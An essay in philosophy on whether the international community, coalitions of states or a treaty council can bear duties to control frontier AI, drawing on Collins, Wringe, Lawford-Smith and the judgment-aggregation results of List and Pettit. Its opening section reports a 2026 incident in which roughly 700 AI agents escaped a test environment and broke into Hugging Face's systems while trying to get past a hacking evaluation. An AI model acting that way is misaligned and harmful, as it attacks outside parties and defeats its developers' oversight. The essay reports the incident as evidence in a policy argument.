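# Whether the international community and coalitions of states can bear duties to control frontier AI risks

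## The question, the kinds of group, and the kinds of duty

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of developing them. Its dangers cross borders, and political leaders often say that "the international community" must keep it under control. The international community is, roughly, all the world's states. It has no government and cannot make decisions as one body, and some philosophers hold that such a group cannot have duties. If they are right, leaders who say that the international community must act have not assigned the duty to anyone.

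The question has some practical urgency. On 21 September 2026 the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the Finnish president's office published. In its first days 22 political leaders endorsed it, according to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The signatories want companies to test their models before deployment and give independent evaluators access to them. They also want the member states of the United Nations (UN) to explore creating a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. The call is not binding, and China and the United States, which The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* describes as the global leaders in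 AI, did not sign it.

### Risks that no state can remove alone

Three dangers dominate the debate. The first is loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways that its developers did not intend and cannot reliably stop. The second is misuse. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, warned the UN Security Council in September 2026 about biological weapons in particular. The third is unsafe racing, in which companies or states skimp on safety because they fear falling behind.

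The clearest recent case of lost control came in July 2026. On 16 July, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced that its own models were behind the breach, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The models had escaped from an OpenAI test environment. METR, an institute that evaluates AI systems, later found that roughly 700 agents had taken part over six days. They were trying to work out how to get past a hacking evaluation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). No human ordered the attack. OpenAI's technical report, summarised in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs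 weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

This is good evidence that a leading developer can lose control of its systems, but much weaker evidence that states have to act together. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that an independent researcher traced related activity back to 13 May and told Reuters that catching it then could have prevented the later breach. Catching it was one company's job. The case for joint action rests instead on the fact that a company or country that makes its own training safer does not change how everybody else trains. More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement in 2026 urging the US government to back an international effort to steer the pace of automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers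 urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarizes their reasoning as being that no single company or country can slow things down alone. Their testimony is useful because they work under the pressures they describe, but it does not show what governments could do if they tried.

### Duty, blame, and whose duty it is

Stephanie Collins (2019), in *The Tripartite Model*, the opening chapter of her book on group duties, distinguishes three meanings of "responsibility". Causal responsibility means having helped to bring something about, and it implies no moral judgement. Blame, or retrospective responsibility, is what an agent can be held to account for after the event. Duty, or prospective responsibility, is what an agent is morally required to do from now on. An agent should presume that a duty settles what to do, although a weightier duty can sometimes override it. Because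 these duties are moral, a state can have one that is not in any treaty.

The Hugging Face breach raises questions about both blame and duty. We can ask whether OpenAI was to blame for carelessness in May, and whether it matters that Hugging Face's chief executive saw no malicious intent. We can also ask what duties OpenAI and the US government have before the next large test. A state that had no part in the breach bears no blame for it, but may still have a duty to help prevent another. It is also possible to violate a duty without being blameworthy. In Collins's example, someone puts poison in a friend's glass, reasonably believing it is gin. That person has violated a duty and owes the friend at least an apology, but is not blameworthy. So an argument that nobody could fairly blame "the international community" would not by itself show that the international community has no duties.

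A second distinction, between duties that belong to a group itself and duties that belong to each of its members, matters more for AI. Collins quotes a British newspaper editorial that said Britain has a moral duty to give safe harbour to more people fleeing conflict. No British citizen, not even the prime minister, can do that alone. Nobody is required to do what they are unable to do, a principle philosophers call "ought implies can", so the duty cannot belong to each British person separately. If the duty exists, it belongs to Britain itself and is more than shorthand for a list of what individual Britons must do.

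People also ascribe duties to less clearly defined groups. In 2012 Ban Ki-moon, then UN secretary-general, said that the international community had a moral responsibility to stop the bloodshed in Syria, which no state could do alone. Collins thinks that this statement, read literally, is a category error. She suggests a charitable reading, on which each state had a duty to take steps towards peace in light of what the others were doing. In a commentary on Australia's obligations, Toni Erskine, a scholar of international politics, argues that states which can achieve little alone can have a shared duty, meaning a duty that several agents hold together and can fulfil only by coordinating. Where no existing organisation is up to the task, she says, these states must help to set up informal "coalitions of the obligated" and act within them. Her main cases are climate change and COVID-19, but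 she says that AI is "arguably" also among the threats that call for this approach.

"The international community must control frontier AI" can mean that the world's states have a duty as a group, that each state has its own duty to take steps toward control, or that the states share a duty. These readings differ on what counts as failure. If each state only has to take steps, a government that has taken them has done its duty, even if nobody brings frontier AI under control. If the group itself has the duty and frontier AI remains uncontrolled, the group has failed, in addition to anything its members did wrong.

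The signatories of the September call were fairly careful not to assume that the world's states already form a single agent. In the passages quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026), they make requests to companies, to governments and regional organisations, and to UN member states. They urge the member states to "explore creating an international institution", which any one government can start doing on its own.

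### Three kinds of group

Collins sorts groups by how they are organised, because she thinks that this determines whether they can have duties. At one end is the group agent (she says "collective"), a group whose decision procedure lets it form aims, decide and act through its members. A decision procedure is a way of reaching decisions that belong to the group and can differ from what its members would each have decided. Collins sets three conditions:

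- The members are committed, at least tacitly, to going along with the results.
- The group's decisions depend on what members say and do, but the procedure differs from the way in which any member decides for herself.
- Members carry out the decisions, and what they do in carrying them out counts as the group's action as well as their own.

This condition is easier to meet than it sounds. Collins's everyday example is a few friends at the beach who talk until they agree on where to have lunch. If each tries to please the others and guesses wrong, they may choose pizza that nobody wanted, but the group has still made a decision. The United Kingdom is an international example, and it makes decisions through Parliament, ministries and courts. Collins argues that some intergovernmental organisations qualify too, but this has to be checked for each organisation.

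To have duties, a group agent must also be able to take moral reasons into account. Collins thinks almost any group with a decision procedure can do this. Her *Collective Responsibility and International Relations* gives North Korea as a possible exception, a state that can act but whose procedures shut out moral considerations.

A coalition is a looser kind of group, whose members share a goal, know that they share it, and are disposed to respond to one another in pursuing it, but have no formal organisation. Strangers sunbathing on the same beach can form one if each wants everybody to keep a polite distance and puts down a towel accordingly. The leaders who signed the September call look like an international example, at least on paper, because they publicly endorsed the same aim and set up no body to make further decisions for them.

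The word "coalition" is used in different senses, which can cause confusion. Collins uses it only for groups without a working decision procedure, so by her definition no coalition is a group agent. Diplomats use it for any set of states that cooperate without a formal organisation, and some of those have rough decision procedures. Collins herself counts some "coalitions of the willing", in which states join together for a military intervention, as group agents. The diplomatic sense is more useful for AI because it leaves open which coalitions can make decisions as a group.

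Members of a coalition must also share the same goal. Two tennis players share a goal if they both want a game, but not if each wants to win. The United States and China are in both positions. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that his country would seek to maintain its leadership in AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026), and the two countries cannot both lead. Xi Jinping said in the same week that both countries had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control. They could share that aim, and if each came to know that the other was serious about it, they would have the beginnings of a coalition.

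An unorganised group has neither a decision procedure nor a commonly known shared goal. The people who happen to be in a pub are one example, and on Collins's account so are the world's states, considered simply as all the states there are. The existence of the UN doesn't change this, because she distinguishes the organisation from the collection of states that belong to it, each of which can also act outside it. The distinction is hard to deny on AI, since Trump said in the speech just mentioned that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. The borders between the three kinds of group are vague, and Collins accepts that a group can pass from one kind to the next with no identifiable moment of change.

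### Three states and a dangerous kind of training

To see the difficulty in a simplified case, suppose that states A, B and C host all the world's frontier training, and that one kind of training is dangerous enough that it ought to stop. Each government can stop it only within its own borders. The danger goes away if all three stop, but it is not reduced if only one or two do. (In reality, a halt in one leading country would probably delay the danger.) Suppose also that all three states are agents that can weigh moral reasons.

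None of A, B and C has a duty to end the dangerous training everywhere, because "ought implies can" and none of them can do it alone. A could have a duty to stop the training at home, but doing only that would protect nobody. Only the three together can produce the one outcome worth having, and whether anyone has a duty to produce it seems to depend on what kind of group they are. They might be an unorganised group, a coalition with a known common aim, or members of a council whose votes they have agreed to obey.

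### The sceptical argument

The sceptic about collective duties argues as follows:

1. A group has a duty to do something only if the group is an agent and is able to do it.
2. A group is an agent, and is able to do what its members cannot do separately, only if it can coordinate rationally, that is, reach decisions that are consistent with one another and have its members carry them out.
3. The world's states cannot coordinate rationally.
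4. So the world's states have no duty, as a group, to control frontier AI.

Premise 1 combines the principle that "ought implies can" with the agency principle, the claim that only agents can have duties. The words "as a group" in the conclusion leave room for each state to have duties of its own, so a government could not cite the argument as permission to do nothing.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which sceptics can defend in three ways. The simplest is to say that the group is not an agent. If A, B and C have no council, three governments make three separate decisions, and no fourth party decides whether all of them stop. Collins defends this version for the actual world. She reasons that responsibility attaches to actions, that only agents act, and that only moral agents can consider moral reasons when choosing how to act. She therefore objects to a 1999 UN report that assigned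 "the international community as a whole" a share of the responsibility for the fall of Srebrenica, the Bosnian town that the UN had declared a safe area. In her view, the Security Council could bear such responsibility, but the world's states as a mere collection could not. Some philosophers reject the agency principle on which this depends, and even those who accept it can point out that states could remove the obstacle by setting up a body that decides for them.

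Suppose that A, B and C do set up a council that votes by majority. The sceptic can now say that the council's decisions are inconsistent. Even if each government's own votes are consistent, the majority might resolve to ban the dangerous training, resolve that a ban requires inspections, and then vote the inspections down. A council that regularly contradicted itself would have no settled decisions for anyone to carry out, so both its status as an agent and its ability to stop anything would be in doubt. But the standard of rationality should not be set too high. Collins asks only for the rough coherence that ordinary people manage, so the sceptic has to show that the inconsistency is persistent or hard to avoid, rather than point to one muddled session.

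In the remaining version, the states have a council and a coherent decision, and the problem is the members' incentives. Soumya Awasthi of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, writes in a Hindustan Times column that each side fears restraint will hand the lead to its rival, and that when Amodei urged companies to pace frontier development, Beijing dismissed the idea as an attempt to hold China back. In the simplified case, A might be willing to stop if it were confident that B and C would stop too. A would then need assurance, which inspections or a treaty body might supply. Or A might prefer to continue even if it knew the others had stopped, in which case assurance would not change its mind. In both cases, an outside observer would see three states that continue training.

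This version concerns ability more than agency, and it is probably what most people have in mind when they call international control of AI unrealistic. It also makes the most doubtful inference of the three, moving from the observation that states will not cooperate to the claim that they cannot. Someone who would rather not keep a promise can still keep it, and a sceptic who relies on incentives has to explain why three reluctant governments are any different.

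## Whether only agents can have duties

The sceptic's first premise depends on the agency principle. If that principle is false, A, B and C could together have a duty to end the dangerous training even without a council. The principle sounds almost obvious. Strangers in a crowd don't decide anything as a crowd, so it seems odd to say the crowd ought to do something. But philosophers who accept the principle have had some trouble explaining why it is true.

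Bill Wringe (2010), in *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection*, tries to show that two natural explanations of why only agents can have duties fail. He focuses on the largest unorganised group, everyone alive who is capable of reasoning, and he came to it through the right to have one's basic needs met. If people have that right, somebody must have a duty to meet those needs. Critics point out that no particular person or institution seems to have this duty, and conclude that the right doesn't exist. Wringe thinks we can instead start from the claim that the right exists and conclude that the duty falls on everyone together. One could argue similarly that people have a right not to live under the threat of an AI catastrophe, and that the world's states together have a duty to remove the threat if no state can do so alone.

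It is harder to argue that humanity has duties as a group than that the world's states do. Humanity has billions of members, most of whom will never communicate with each other. There are only about 200 states, each with its own decision procedure and diplomats, and few of them host frontier training. Some of Wringe's claims about humanity sound strained but become quite natural when we apply them to governments.

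One quick reply to the objection that only agents can have duties is that anything with duties counts as an agent because it has them. Wringe finds this reply tempting but doesn't rely on it, because it would persuade only people who already had good grounds for believing in the duties.

### From "can" to "agent"

The agency principle seems to follow from "ought implies can". If a group ought to do something, then it can do it, and anything that can do things in the relevant sense is presumably an agent. Wringe replies that a group that isn't an agent may be able to become one and then act, just as someone with an empty wallet still has a duty to repay a loan if she can go to the bank first. "Ought implies can" would then rule out duties only for groups that could not become agents. A sceptic about duties of the world's population would have to show that it could not organise itself, and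 Wringe doubts that anyone can show this by philosophical argument alone. A, B and C seem able to organise themselves, since governments have set up joint bodies before.

He also considers the worry that a mere collection of people isn't a thing, and so has no potential to become anything. He replies that we recognise plenty of groups that do nothing together, such as the passengers on a train or the dispirited supporters of a losing football team. He accepts that there may be no group whose only members are Hillary Clinton, the footballer Zinedine Zidane and his own six-year-old son. The states that host frontier training have more in common than the passengers do, because the safety of each depends on what the others allow.

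### Collins's dilemma

Collins thinks that the appeal to potential fails at the step where the group is supposed to turn itself into an agent. Her argument is about "the affluent", but she says it applies equally to the international community. Her opponent reasons that the international community could become a moral agent and would have duties if it were one. Because becoming an agent is a means to fulfilling those duties, the opponent concludes that the international community has a duty to become one. Collins asks whether becoming an agent is an action.

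- Suppose that it is an action. Only agents can act, so the international community would have to be an agent before it became one, which is impossible.
- Suppose that it isn't an action. Then it may happen to the international community, but the international community doesn't do it, and so it doesn't look like something that the international community could have a duty to do.

Collins lists Wringe among those who use the kind of argument she attacks, though she allows that he may mean only that each member has a duty. Wringe had already answered the first half of the dilemma. If only a group agent could create a group agent, none could exist unless some had always existed. But people often found companies through individual acts, such as agreeing to a set of rules. When governments found an international organisation, each signs for itself, and no earlier body has to found it for them.

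This protects Wringe from the first half but not the second, because he agrees that becoming an agent isn't something the group does. It isn't clear how much this should trouble him, since people have duties about things that aren't actions. A pilot who flies tomorrow morning has a duty to be sober by then. Becoming sober is a process in her body, but she has the duty because she can stop drinking, which leads to it. A council would also result from steps that A, B and C can take. The comparison is imperfect, since the pilot who stops drinking is the same person who ends up sober, whereas three governments would have to take the steps towards a council, and none of them can create it alone.

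So the dilemma leaves open whether a group can have a duty to do what its members can do together. Collins would say no, but in this chapter she assumes the agency principle without arguing for it, so her dilemma gives no independent reason to believe it.

### What "we" can do

Holly Lawford-Smith (2015), in *What 'We'?*, does offer such a reason. She objects to claims like "we must mobilise" against climate change when the "we" is not an organised group. She accepts that some such claims are shorthand for saying that each member has a duty. If a supermarket will stop supplying plastic bags only if no customer complains, then "the customers should not complain" means that each of them should not. But what one person should do often depends on the others. Suppose three friends find a broken-down car that will move only if all three push, and two of them walk away because they dislike the driver.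 The third has no duty to push uselessly on her own. At most she has a duty to push if the others do, or if they show that they are willing.

The three states resemble both examples. Success requires all of them, as with the customers, but A may know that B and C will refuse. Unless the claim that they "must stop" is shorthand for three separate duties, it has to be about the group, and Lawford-Smith thinks that is its mistake.

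Lawford-Smith argues that the "can" in "ought implies can" must mean something like ability: if the person tried, she would probably succeed. Consistency with the laws of nature is not enough, because a student whose flatmate has locked her in the bathroom can't come to a protest, even though her being there would break no law of nature. Lawford-Smith doesn't see how to apply this test to an unorganised group such as "university students". Individual students can try to protest, but it is hard to say what it would mean for the group to try.

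A group doesn't have the ability to produce a good result just because its members' separate actions sometimes add up to one. In one of her examples, a cattle farm will close if fewer than 60% of its regular customers place orders this month. Enough of them happen not to order because they are ill, travelling or have been given food. The customers have closed the farm, but only by a fluke, and nobody would say they had the ability to do it.

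A case from the philosopher Virginia Held is harder for Lawford-Smith to answer. One passenger in a subway car strangles another while five strangers look on. None of the five could stop the attacker alone, but two or more of them very probably could, and what they need to do is obvious. Decent strangers might manage this reliably without a leader. Lawford-Smith suggests that people who respond to one another this well may already be an agent. She is more confident of another answer, that each passenger has a duty to respond to what the others are doing and that a further duty of all five adds nothing. Either way, people coordinate spontaneously only when they share an aim and can see what their own part is. Frontier AI doesn't meet these conditions, because governments would have to agree on which training is too dangerous and on how to check that it has stopped.

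Lawford-Smith also rejects the argument that a group must have had a duty to avoid a harm because it is to blame for that harm. Suppose a hundred people, on a hundred consecutive days, each drop litter into a small lake, and eventually the fish die. The argument would blame the group and infer that it had a duty not to pollute the lake. Lawford-Smith replies that the group is not to blame, because nobody is to blame for doing what they had no duty to avoid, and only the hundred individuals could have duties. Each is to blame for littering, but those small amounts of blame may not add up to anything proportionate to the loss of the fish. If several countries' AI projects together caused a disaster that none would have caused alone, her view implies that the total blame might likewise be too small for the harm.

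### What "they" can do

In *Global Obligations, Collective Capacities, and 'Ought Implies Can'* (2020), Wringe replies that Lawford-Smith has asked the wrong question. She asks whether the group would succeed if *it* tried, but for several people we should ask whether *they* would succeed if each of them tried. We can say that students surrounded a building without meaning that any one of them did. Likewise, several people can lift a rock that none of them could lift alone, without being a group agent. Wringe notes that before the 2017 British election, Theresa May and Jeremy Corbyn could make the result close, yet nobody would conclude that these leaders of opposing parties had formed an agent. Rivals can therefore be able to do something together, which matters here because the AI powers are rivals.

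Wringe tests whether this is the "can" that matters for duties by looking at excuses. Suppose a boat is taking on water close to land. Some passengers can swim ashore easily and others can't swim at all. The crew could land the non-swimmers if the swimmers got out, but the passengers have no time to set up a decision procedure. If the swimmers stay put and the others drown, the swimmers can't excuse themselves by saying that they were unable to save them. Yet on Lawford-Smith's test the swimmers were unable to, because as a group they were not an agent.

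The example is good evidence that unorganised people can do things together, but weaker evidence that they have duties as a group. Lawford-Smith could reply that each swimmer had a duty to jump, and that this is enough to explain what went wrong. Wringe himself calls the group-duty explanation attractive but not compulsory, and says his paper aims only to remove an objection.

Another example is closer to the situation of the AI powers. In earlier work, Lawford-Smith said that the soldiers of the German army in 1940 could not have launched a coup against Hitler, because they had good reason to distrust one another. Wringe replies that they may well have been able to stop him, in the sense that they would have succeeded if each had tried in the right way. If we still think they had no duty to do it, their fear and the risk of betrayal could explain why. This seems right, because distrust can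 make acting together dangerous, and sometimes excuse people from doing it, without making it impossible.

Felix Pinkert, whose view Wringe discusses in the same paper, sets a stricter standard. Roughly, he thinks people can do something together only if one way of doing it stands out and each believes that her own part in it is necessary. Governments that see no promising route to controlling AI would fail this test. Wringe objects that rescuers may save a drowning crew one by one, seeing only the next step each time and hoping that the rest will follow. He also objects that Pinkert's standard would let people shrink their duties by spreading pessimism. Under that standard, a government that convinced everyone that control was hopeless would cancel the group's duty, along with any duty of its own that depended on it.

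Collins has since accepted much of this. In *Abilities and Obligations*, she argues that unorganised groups do have abilities. On her definition, such a group is able to produce an outcome if each member can do their part in a pattern of behaviour that would robustly secure it. Humanity is therefore able to have everyone who can touch their nose do so at four o'clock next Tuesday. The example seems silly only because nobody has a reason to do it. But fifty philosophers at a conference are not able to all hit the bull's eye tonight, because somebody would probably miss however hard they all tried.

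By this definition, A, B and C are able to end the dangerous training without a council, provided that each can reliably stop it at home. If secret projects often evaded their own governments, the case would be more like the darts example. Collins sees it as an advantage of her definition that people can't claim to be unable when they are only unwilling. She leaves open whether duties require a more demanding kind of ability, but her argument against group duties no longer depends on the answer.

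### Who can act on a duty

The other support for the agency principle is what Wringe calls the addressability requirement. A claim about a duty makes sense only if it has an addressee whose behaviour or attitudes might change if they accepted it. This would explain why we don't assign duties to rocks or animals, which can't deliberate about them, and an unorganised group can't deliberate either.

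Wringe accepts the requirement but denies that the addressee must be the one who has the duty. For example, young children at a theatre performance for a mixed audience ought not to make a lot of noise, but the addressees of this duty are their parents, who have a different duty to keep the children fairly quiet. Similarly, when an unorganised group has a duty, the addressees are its members, and each acquires a duty to do something suitably related to what the group ought to do.

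Wringe's main example is Germany in 1945. One might think that the German people had a duty to hold members of the Nazi regime legally liable for acts that were illegal even under the laws of the time. After the Allied victory, they had no state that could do this. Individual Germans couldn't do it either, because legal liability requires a working legal system. On his account, the German people's duty was addressed to individual Germans. It gave them a duty to organise themselves so that a state with just courts could come into being, though other considerations could perhaps outweigh that duty.

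The example explains how a group's duty could matter to people who can't fulfil it themselves, but it doesn't establish that the group had a duty. Collins could say that each German had a duty to help create such a state because the trials would be valuable, without claiming that the German people had a duty as a group. The theatre example has a similar weakness. She thinks that children who can't process moral reasons have no duties, so only the parents would have one.

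Wringe admits that it may be unclear which member has to do what. He replies that people often have to work out what their duties are, and that this doesn't make the duties indefinite. But he grants that his theory is incomplete here, and the gap is large for AI. A government that learns only that the world's states must control frontier AI doesn't know whether to halt a project, fund inspectors or call a conference.

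Collins exploits this gap in a newer argument. She holds that the function of duties is to guide decisions, so only something that can make decisions can have a duty, and that unorganised groups can't make decisions. Even if every member decides to pursue the same goal, or persuades the others to, each still has the final say over her own decision. Making those decisions conditional on each other doesn't change this. Suppose a driver resolves to turn left if the car ahead does. Both drivers' decisions cause her turn, but they haven't made a decision as a group. By the same reasoning, if A, B and C each publicly promised to stop if the others did, they would still have made three separate decisions.

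She had defended both premises in her 2019 book. After several critics, including Wringe, attacked that defence, she acknowledged large gaps in it and developed a new one.

One could reply that the members might hold a duty jointly, since they can make decisions even if the group can't. Collins answers that a duty such as "halt climate change" is too remote from what any one person can decide. If aliens broadcast the command from a giant loudspeaker, nobody could simply act on it. Wringe's example of the parents suggests a response, since people can act on a demand by working out what it requires of them. More importantly for AI, Collins limits her conclusion to large groups like humanity, and says that joint duties may be more plausible when there are only two people. A group of three governments is much closer in size to two people than to eight billion, so her argument is fairly strong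 against a duty of humanity but doesn't settle whether a handful of AI powers could share one.

Blomberg and Petersson argue in *Team reasoning and collective moral obligation* that several agents have a duty together only if each can see the situation from the group's perspective and deliberate about what they ought to do together. Officials from A, B and C could plausibly do this. But on this account the group's duty doesn't imply that any member has a duty to contribute, so it might not require a reluctant government to do anything.

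In *Groups and Second-Person Competence*, Nicolai Knudsen (2025) asks when we can address demands to a loosely structured group, as when someone tells her family "you all owe me an apology". He argues that the group's members must jointly be capable of sympathy, of acting on it, and of attitudes like guilt. Families and bystanders may meet this standard, but it is much less clear what would count as joint sympathy among governments.

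### What difference it makes

Lawford-Smith says that she and Wringe, in his later paper, agree that people should take steps towards forming groups that can act. Wringe thinks people have this duty because the wider group they belong to has a duty, whereas Lawford-Smith and Collins think they have it because of the good that an organised group could do.

The difference shows when honest efforts fail. Suppose A, B and C negotiate in good faith but can't agree on inspections, and the dangerous training continues. Lawford-Smith would say that nobody has violated a duty. She even accepts that we couldn't call the resulting harm "avoidable", because no agent controlled it, though she admits that this is unsatisfying. Collins's account of ability offers a way to avoid this conclusion, since the three states may have been able to prevent the harm even if they had no duty as a group to do so.

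Wringe (2025), in *Collective Regret and Collective Obligation without Collective Agents*, starts from the same dissatisfaction. He argues that people who could have helped prevent a harm may appropriately feel collective regret even if no existing agent could have prevented it, as long as they could have formed one that would have. He takes this as evidence that unorganised groups can have duties. This evidence is suggestive, but someone could regret what "we" failed to do without believing that "we" had a duty, especially if Collins is right that groups can have abilities without duties.

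Whether or not the three governments should feel such regret, both views give them a reason to return to the negotiations. On Wringe's view, the group has still not fulfilled its duty, and on Lawford-Smith's, the governments can still secure the good.

The source of the duties may also affect who has them. If the duty to organise comes from a duty that A, B and C have together, it falls on those three because they are the group's members. A fourth state with no frontier training, or a company, would need some other reason to help. If the duty comes from the good that a council could do, it can fall on anyone well placed to help set it up. Collins says that outsiders can have a responsibility to help turn an unorganised group into an agent. On her view, a small state that all three governments trust might have a duty to host the talks.

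## Whether states that vote together can decide consistently

Suppose the talks succeed and A, B and C set up a council that decides by majority vote. The sceptic's second argument was that such a council may contradict itself even if each government is consistent.

The council might resolve that training must stop under certain conditions, that those conditions hold, and that training may continue. An inspector wouldn't know whether to shut down a data centre. Each government could cite whichever resolution it liked, so in practice the three governments would be deciding separately again.

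Majority votes can produce inconsistent decisions even when they are held months apart. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) gives the example of a political party that decides by majority vote in January to promise lower taxes, and in June to promise more defence spending. In September it has to decide whether to cut spending elsewhere. If a majority votes against cuts, the party can't keep both promises without borrowing.

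### The discursive dilemma

Suppose the treaty requires the three states to stop a kind of training if and only if (p) the training has passed a danger threshold and (q) safeguards cannot contain the danger. All three governments accept this rule. A thinks both conditions hold. B agrees that the training has passed the threshold but trusts the safeguards. C distrusts the safeguards but thinks the training is still below the threshold.

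| | Has training passed the threshold (p)? | Are the safeguards inadequate (q)? | Must training stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The council accepted both conditions for a stop but rejected the stop, though no government reasoned badly. A and B formed the majority on the threshold, and A and C formed the majority on the safeguards. Only A accepted both conditions, so only A voted for the stop.

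The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this pattern in courts. On a panel of three judges, one majority may find that a contract forbade an action and another that the defendant did it, yet a third majority may find that the defendant isn't liable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* explains that Pettit later called the problem the "discursive dilemma" because it can arise in any group that needs a common position on several connected questions.

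The problem can get worse as the number of conditions grows. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three workers who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to buy it only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different condition, so two of the three accept each condition, but all three oppose the sacrifice. If the treaty set three conditions for a stop, a majority of the council could likewise accept each one even though every member opposed the stop.

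Members may also disagree about the rule itself. *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules* (Dietrich and List 2007) gives the example of a three-member government that decides by majority that another country has no weapons of mass destruction, and that action against it is right if and only if it has them, but then votes for action.

List's *Social Choice Theory* states that majority voting can produce a contradiction if and only if the questions allow a set of three or more answers that are inconsistent together but become consistent when any one of them is removed. Under the treaty's rule, "threshold passed", "safeguards inadequate" and "no stop" form such a set. A treaty with only one condition for a stop would avoid this risk. "Threshold passed" and "no stop" would then contradict each other directly, and because any two majorities share at least one member, majorities could accept both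 only if some government held both views at once.

### The impossibility theorem

Majority voting is only one possible rule, so the sceptic needs to show that others fail too. List and Pettit prove something close to this. They consider rules that turn the members' answers into answers for the group, and they set three conditions on how a rule treats members and questions:

- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of views, as long as each member's own views are complete, consistent and include what they logically imply.
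- **Anonymity:** it doesn't matter which members hold a view, only how many.
- **Systematicity:** the group's answer to a question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.

They also want the group's answers to be as rational as the members' own:

- **Completeness:** for every claim under discussion, the group accepts either the claim or its negation.
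- **Consistency:** the group never accepts both a claim and its negation.
- **Deductive closure:** the group accepts any claim under discussion that follows from what it has already accepted.

The theorem is that no rule satisfies all six conditions if two or more members vote on two independent claims and on whether both are true. The treaty creates this situation because "stop" amounts to "both p and q".

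The votes in the table show why. The answers "p", "q" and "not both" have two supporters each. Anonymity means it doesn't matter which two, and systematicity means it doesn't matter which question they are answering. So the council must accept all three answers or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "both", since it has refused "not both". But "both" implies p, which it has also refused.

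With only two states, a tie is enough to cause the problem. If one thinks training must stop and the other disagrees, "stop" and "don't stop" have equal support, so the council must accept both or neither. The three-state case is more interesting because the problem arises without a tie. List adds that the impossibility remains even if we replace anonymity with the much weaker requirement that no single member dictates every answer.

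The theorem shows that any rule satisfying the first three conditions will fail to give fully rational answers for at least one combination of views, but not that contradictions are common. If C rejected both p and q, for example, majorities would accept p but reject q and the stop. Those answers are consistent and match B's view.

List and Pettit describe a general pattern of this kind. Suppose an odd number of members can be lined up in a single order so that, on every question, those who answer yes are all on one side of those who answer no. The majority then always agrees with the middle member, so its views are consistent if that member's are. Governments that differ mainly in how worried they are about AI might fit the pattern. B and C don't fit it in the original case, because they're worried about different things. List and Pettit mention that discussion might bring members' views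 into line, but they don't assume it will.

### Voting on the conditions or on the stop

The council can avoid the contradiction by giving up one of the six conditions, but whether training stops depends on which one.

Under premise-based voting, the council votes only on p and q, then applies the treaty's rule to determine whether training stops. Both conditions pass, so training stops even though B and C think it shouldn't. This gives up systematicity, because the council no longer decides the last question in the same way as the others. A group agent's decisions are supposed to be able to differ from those its members would each have made, though the result may look undemocratic. The council can also explain its decision by pointing to the two conditions. The method is harder to defend in a case like the workers', where it would impose a measure that every member opposes.

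It also requires agreement on which questions are the premises. List and Pettit note that one person's premise may be another's conclusion. B could argue that a stop is so clearly unjustified that the safeguards must be adequate. A treaty that lists the conditions for a stop largely settles this in advance, an advantage over a political party that has to justify its policies as it goes along.

Under conclusion-based voting, the council votes only on whether to stop. B and C outvote A, and training continues. The council avoids contradicting itself by taking no position on p or q, but this leaves its judgments incomplete and makes it hard to decide anything else that depends on p or q. If a company asks whether it has to improve its safeguards, the council has no answer, since B thinks they are adequate and C thinks they aren't. The council also has no shared reason to give other countries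 for letting training continue.

This seems to favour premise-based voting, but only if governments vote honestly. B believes that training has passed the threshold but doesn't want it to stop. If B votes against p, only A supports p, so the condition fails and training continues. C could get the same result by voting against q.

Dietrich and List (2007) show that premise-based voting is immune to strategic manipulation only when members are "reason-oriented", meaning roughly that they want the group to get the premises right. Conclusion-based voting is less vulnerable. If members care only about the outcome, the two methods lead to the same decisions in equilibrium, when no member can do better by changing its vote.

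So premise-based voting may achieve little among governments that care only about whether they can keep training. It could also do harm by putting a false finding on the record. If B votes strategically, the council declares that training is below the danger threshold, though two of its three members believe the opposite. Under conclusion-based voting, B could vote to continue without misreporting its belief about the danger.

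### Fixing an order of questions

The council could instead take the questions one at a time and let earlier answers constrain later ones. If it votes on p and then on q, it accepts both and has to stop the training. If it votes first on whether to stop, it decides to continue. If it then votes on p, it accepts p and must declare the safeguards adequate, even though a majority, A and C, believe that they aren't.

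States can vote on the three questions in six different orders. Training stops in the two orders where they vote last on whether to stop it, and continues in the other four. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore decide the outcome. Fixing the order in the treaty would take this power from the chair, but it would also give states a reason to fight over the order during drafting.

Votes between policies can have a similar problem. Suppose that the council compares a halt, a licensing system and no restrictions:

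- A prefers a halt to licensing, and licensing to no restrictions.
- B prefers licensing to no restrictions, and no restrictions to a halt.
- C prefers no restrictions to a halt, and a halt to licensing, perhaps because it expects the licences to go to its rivals.

A halt then beats licensing by two votes to one, licensing beats no restrictions, and no restrictions beats a halt. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet discovered cycles like this, in which every option loses to another. If the council eliminates options in successive votes, the option that enters last wins. List points out that the cycle has the same structure as the discursive dilemma if we treat "a halt is better than licensing" and the other comparisons as claims that members accept or reject. But states in a cycle may agree on every fact and still want different things, whereas B and C disagree about facts in the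 treaty case.

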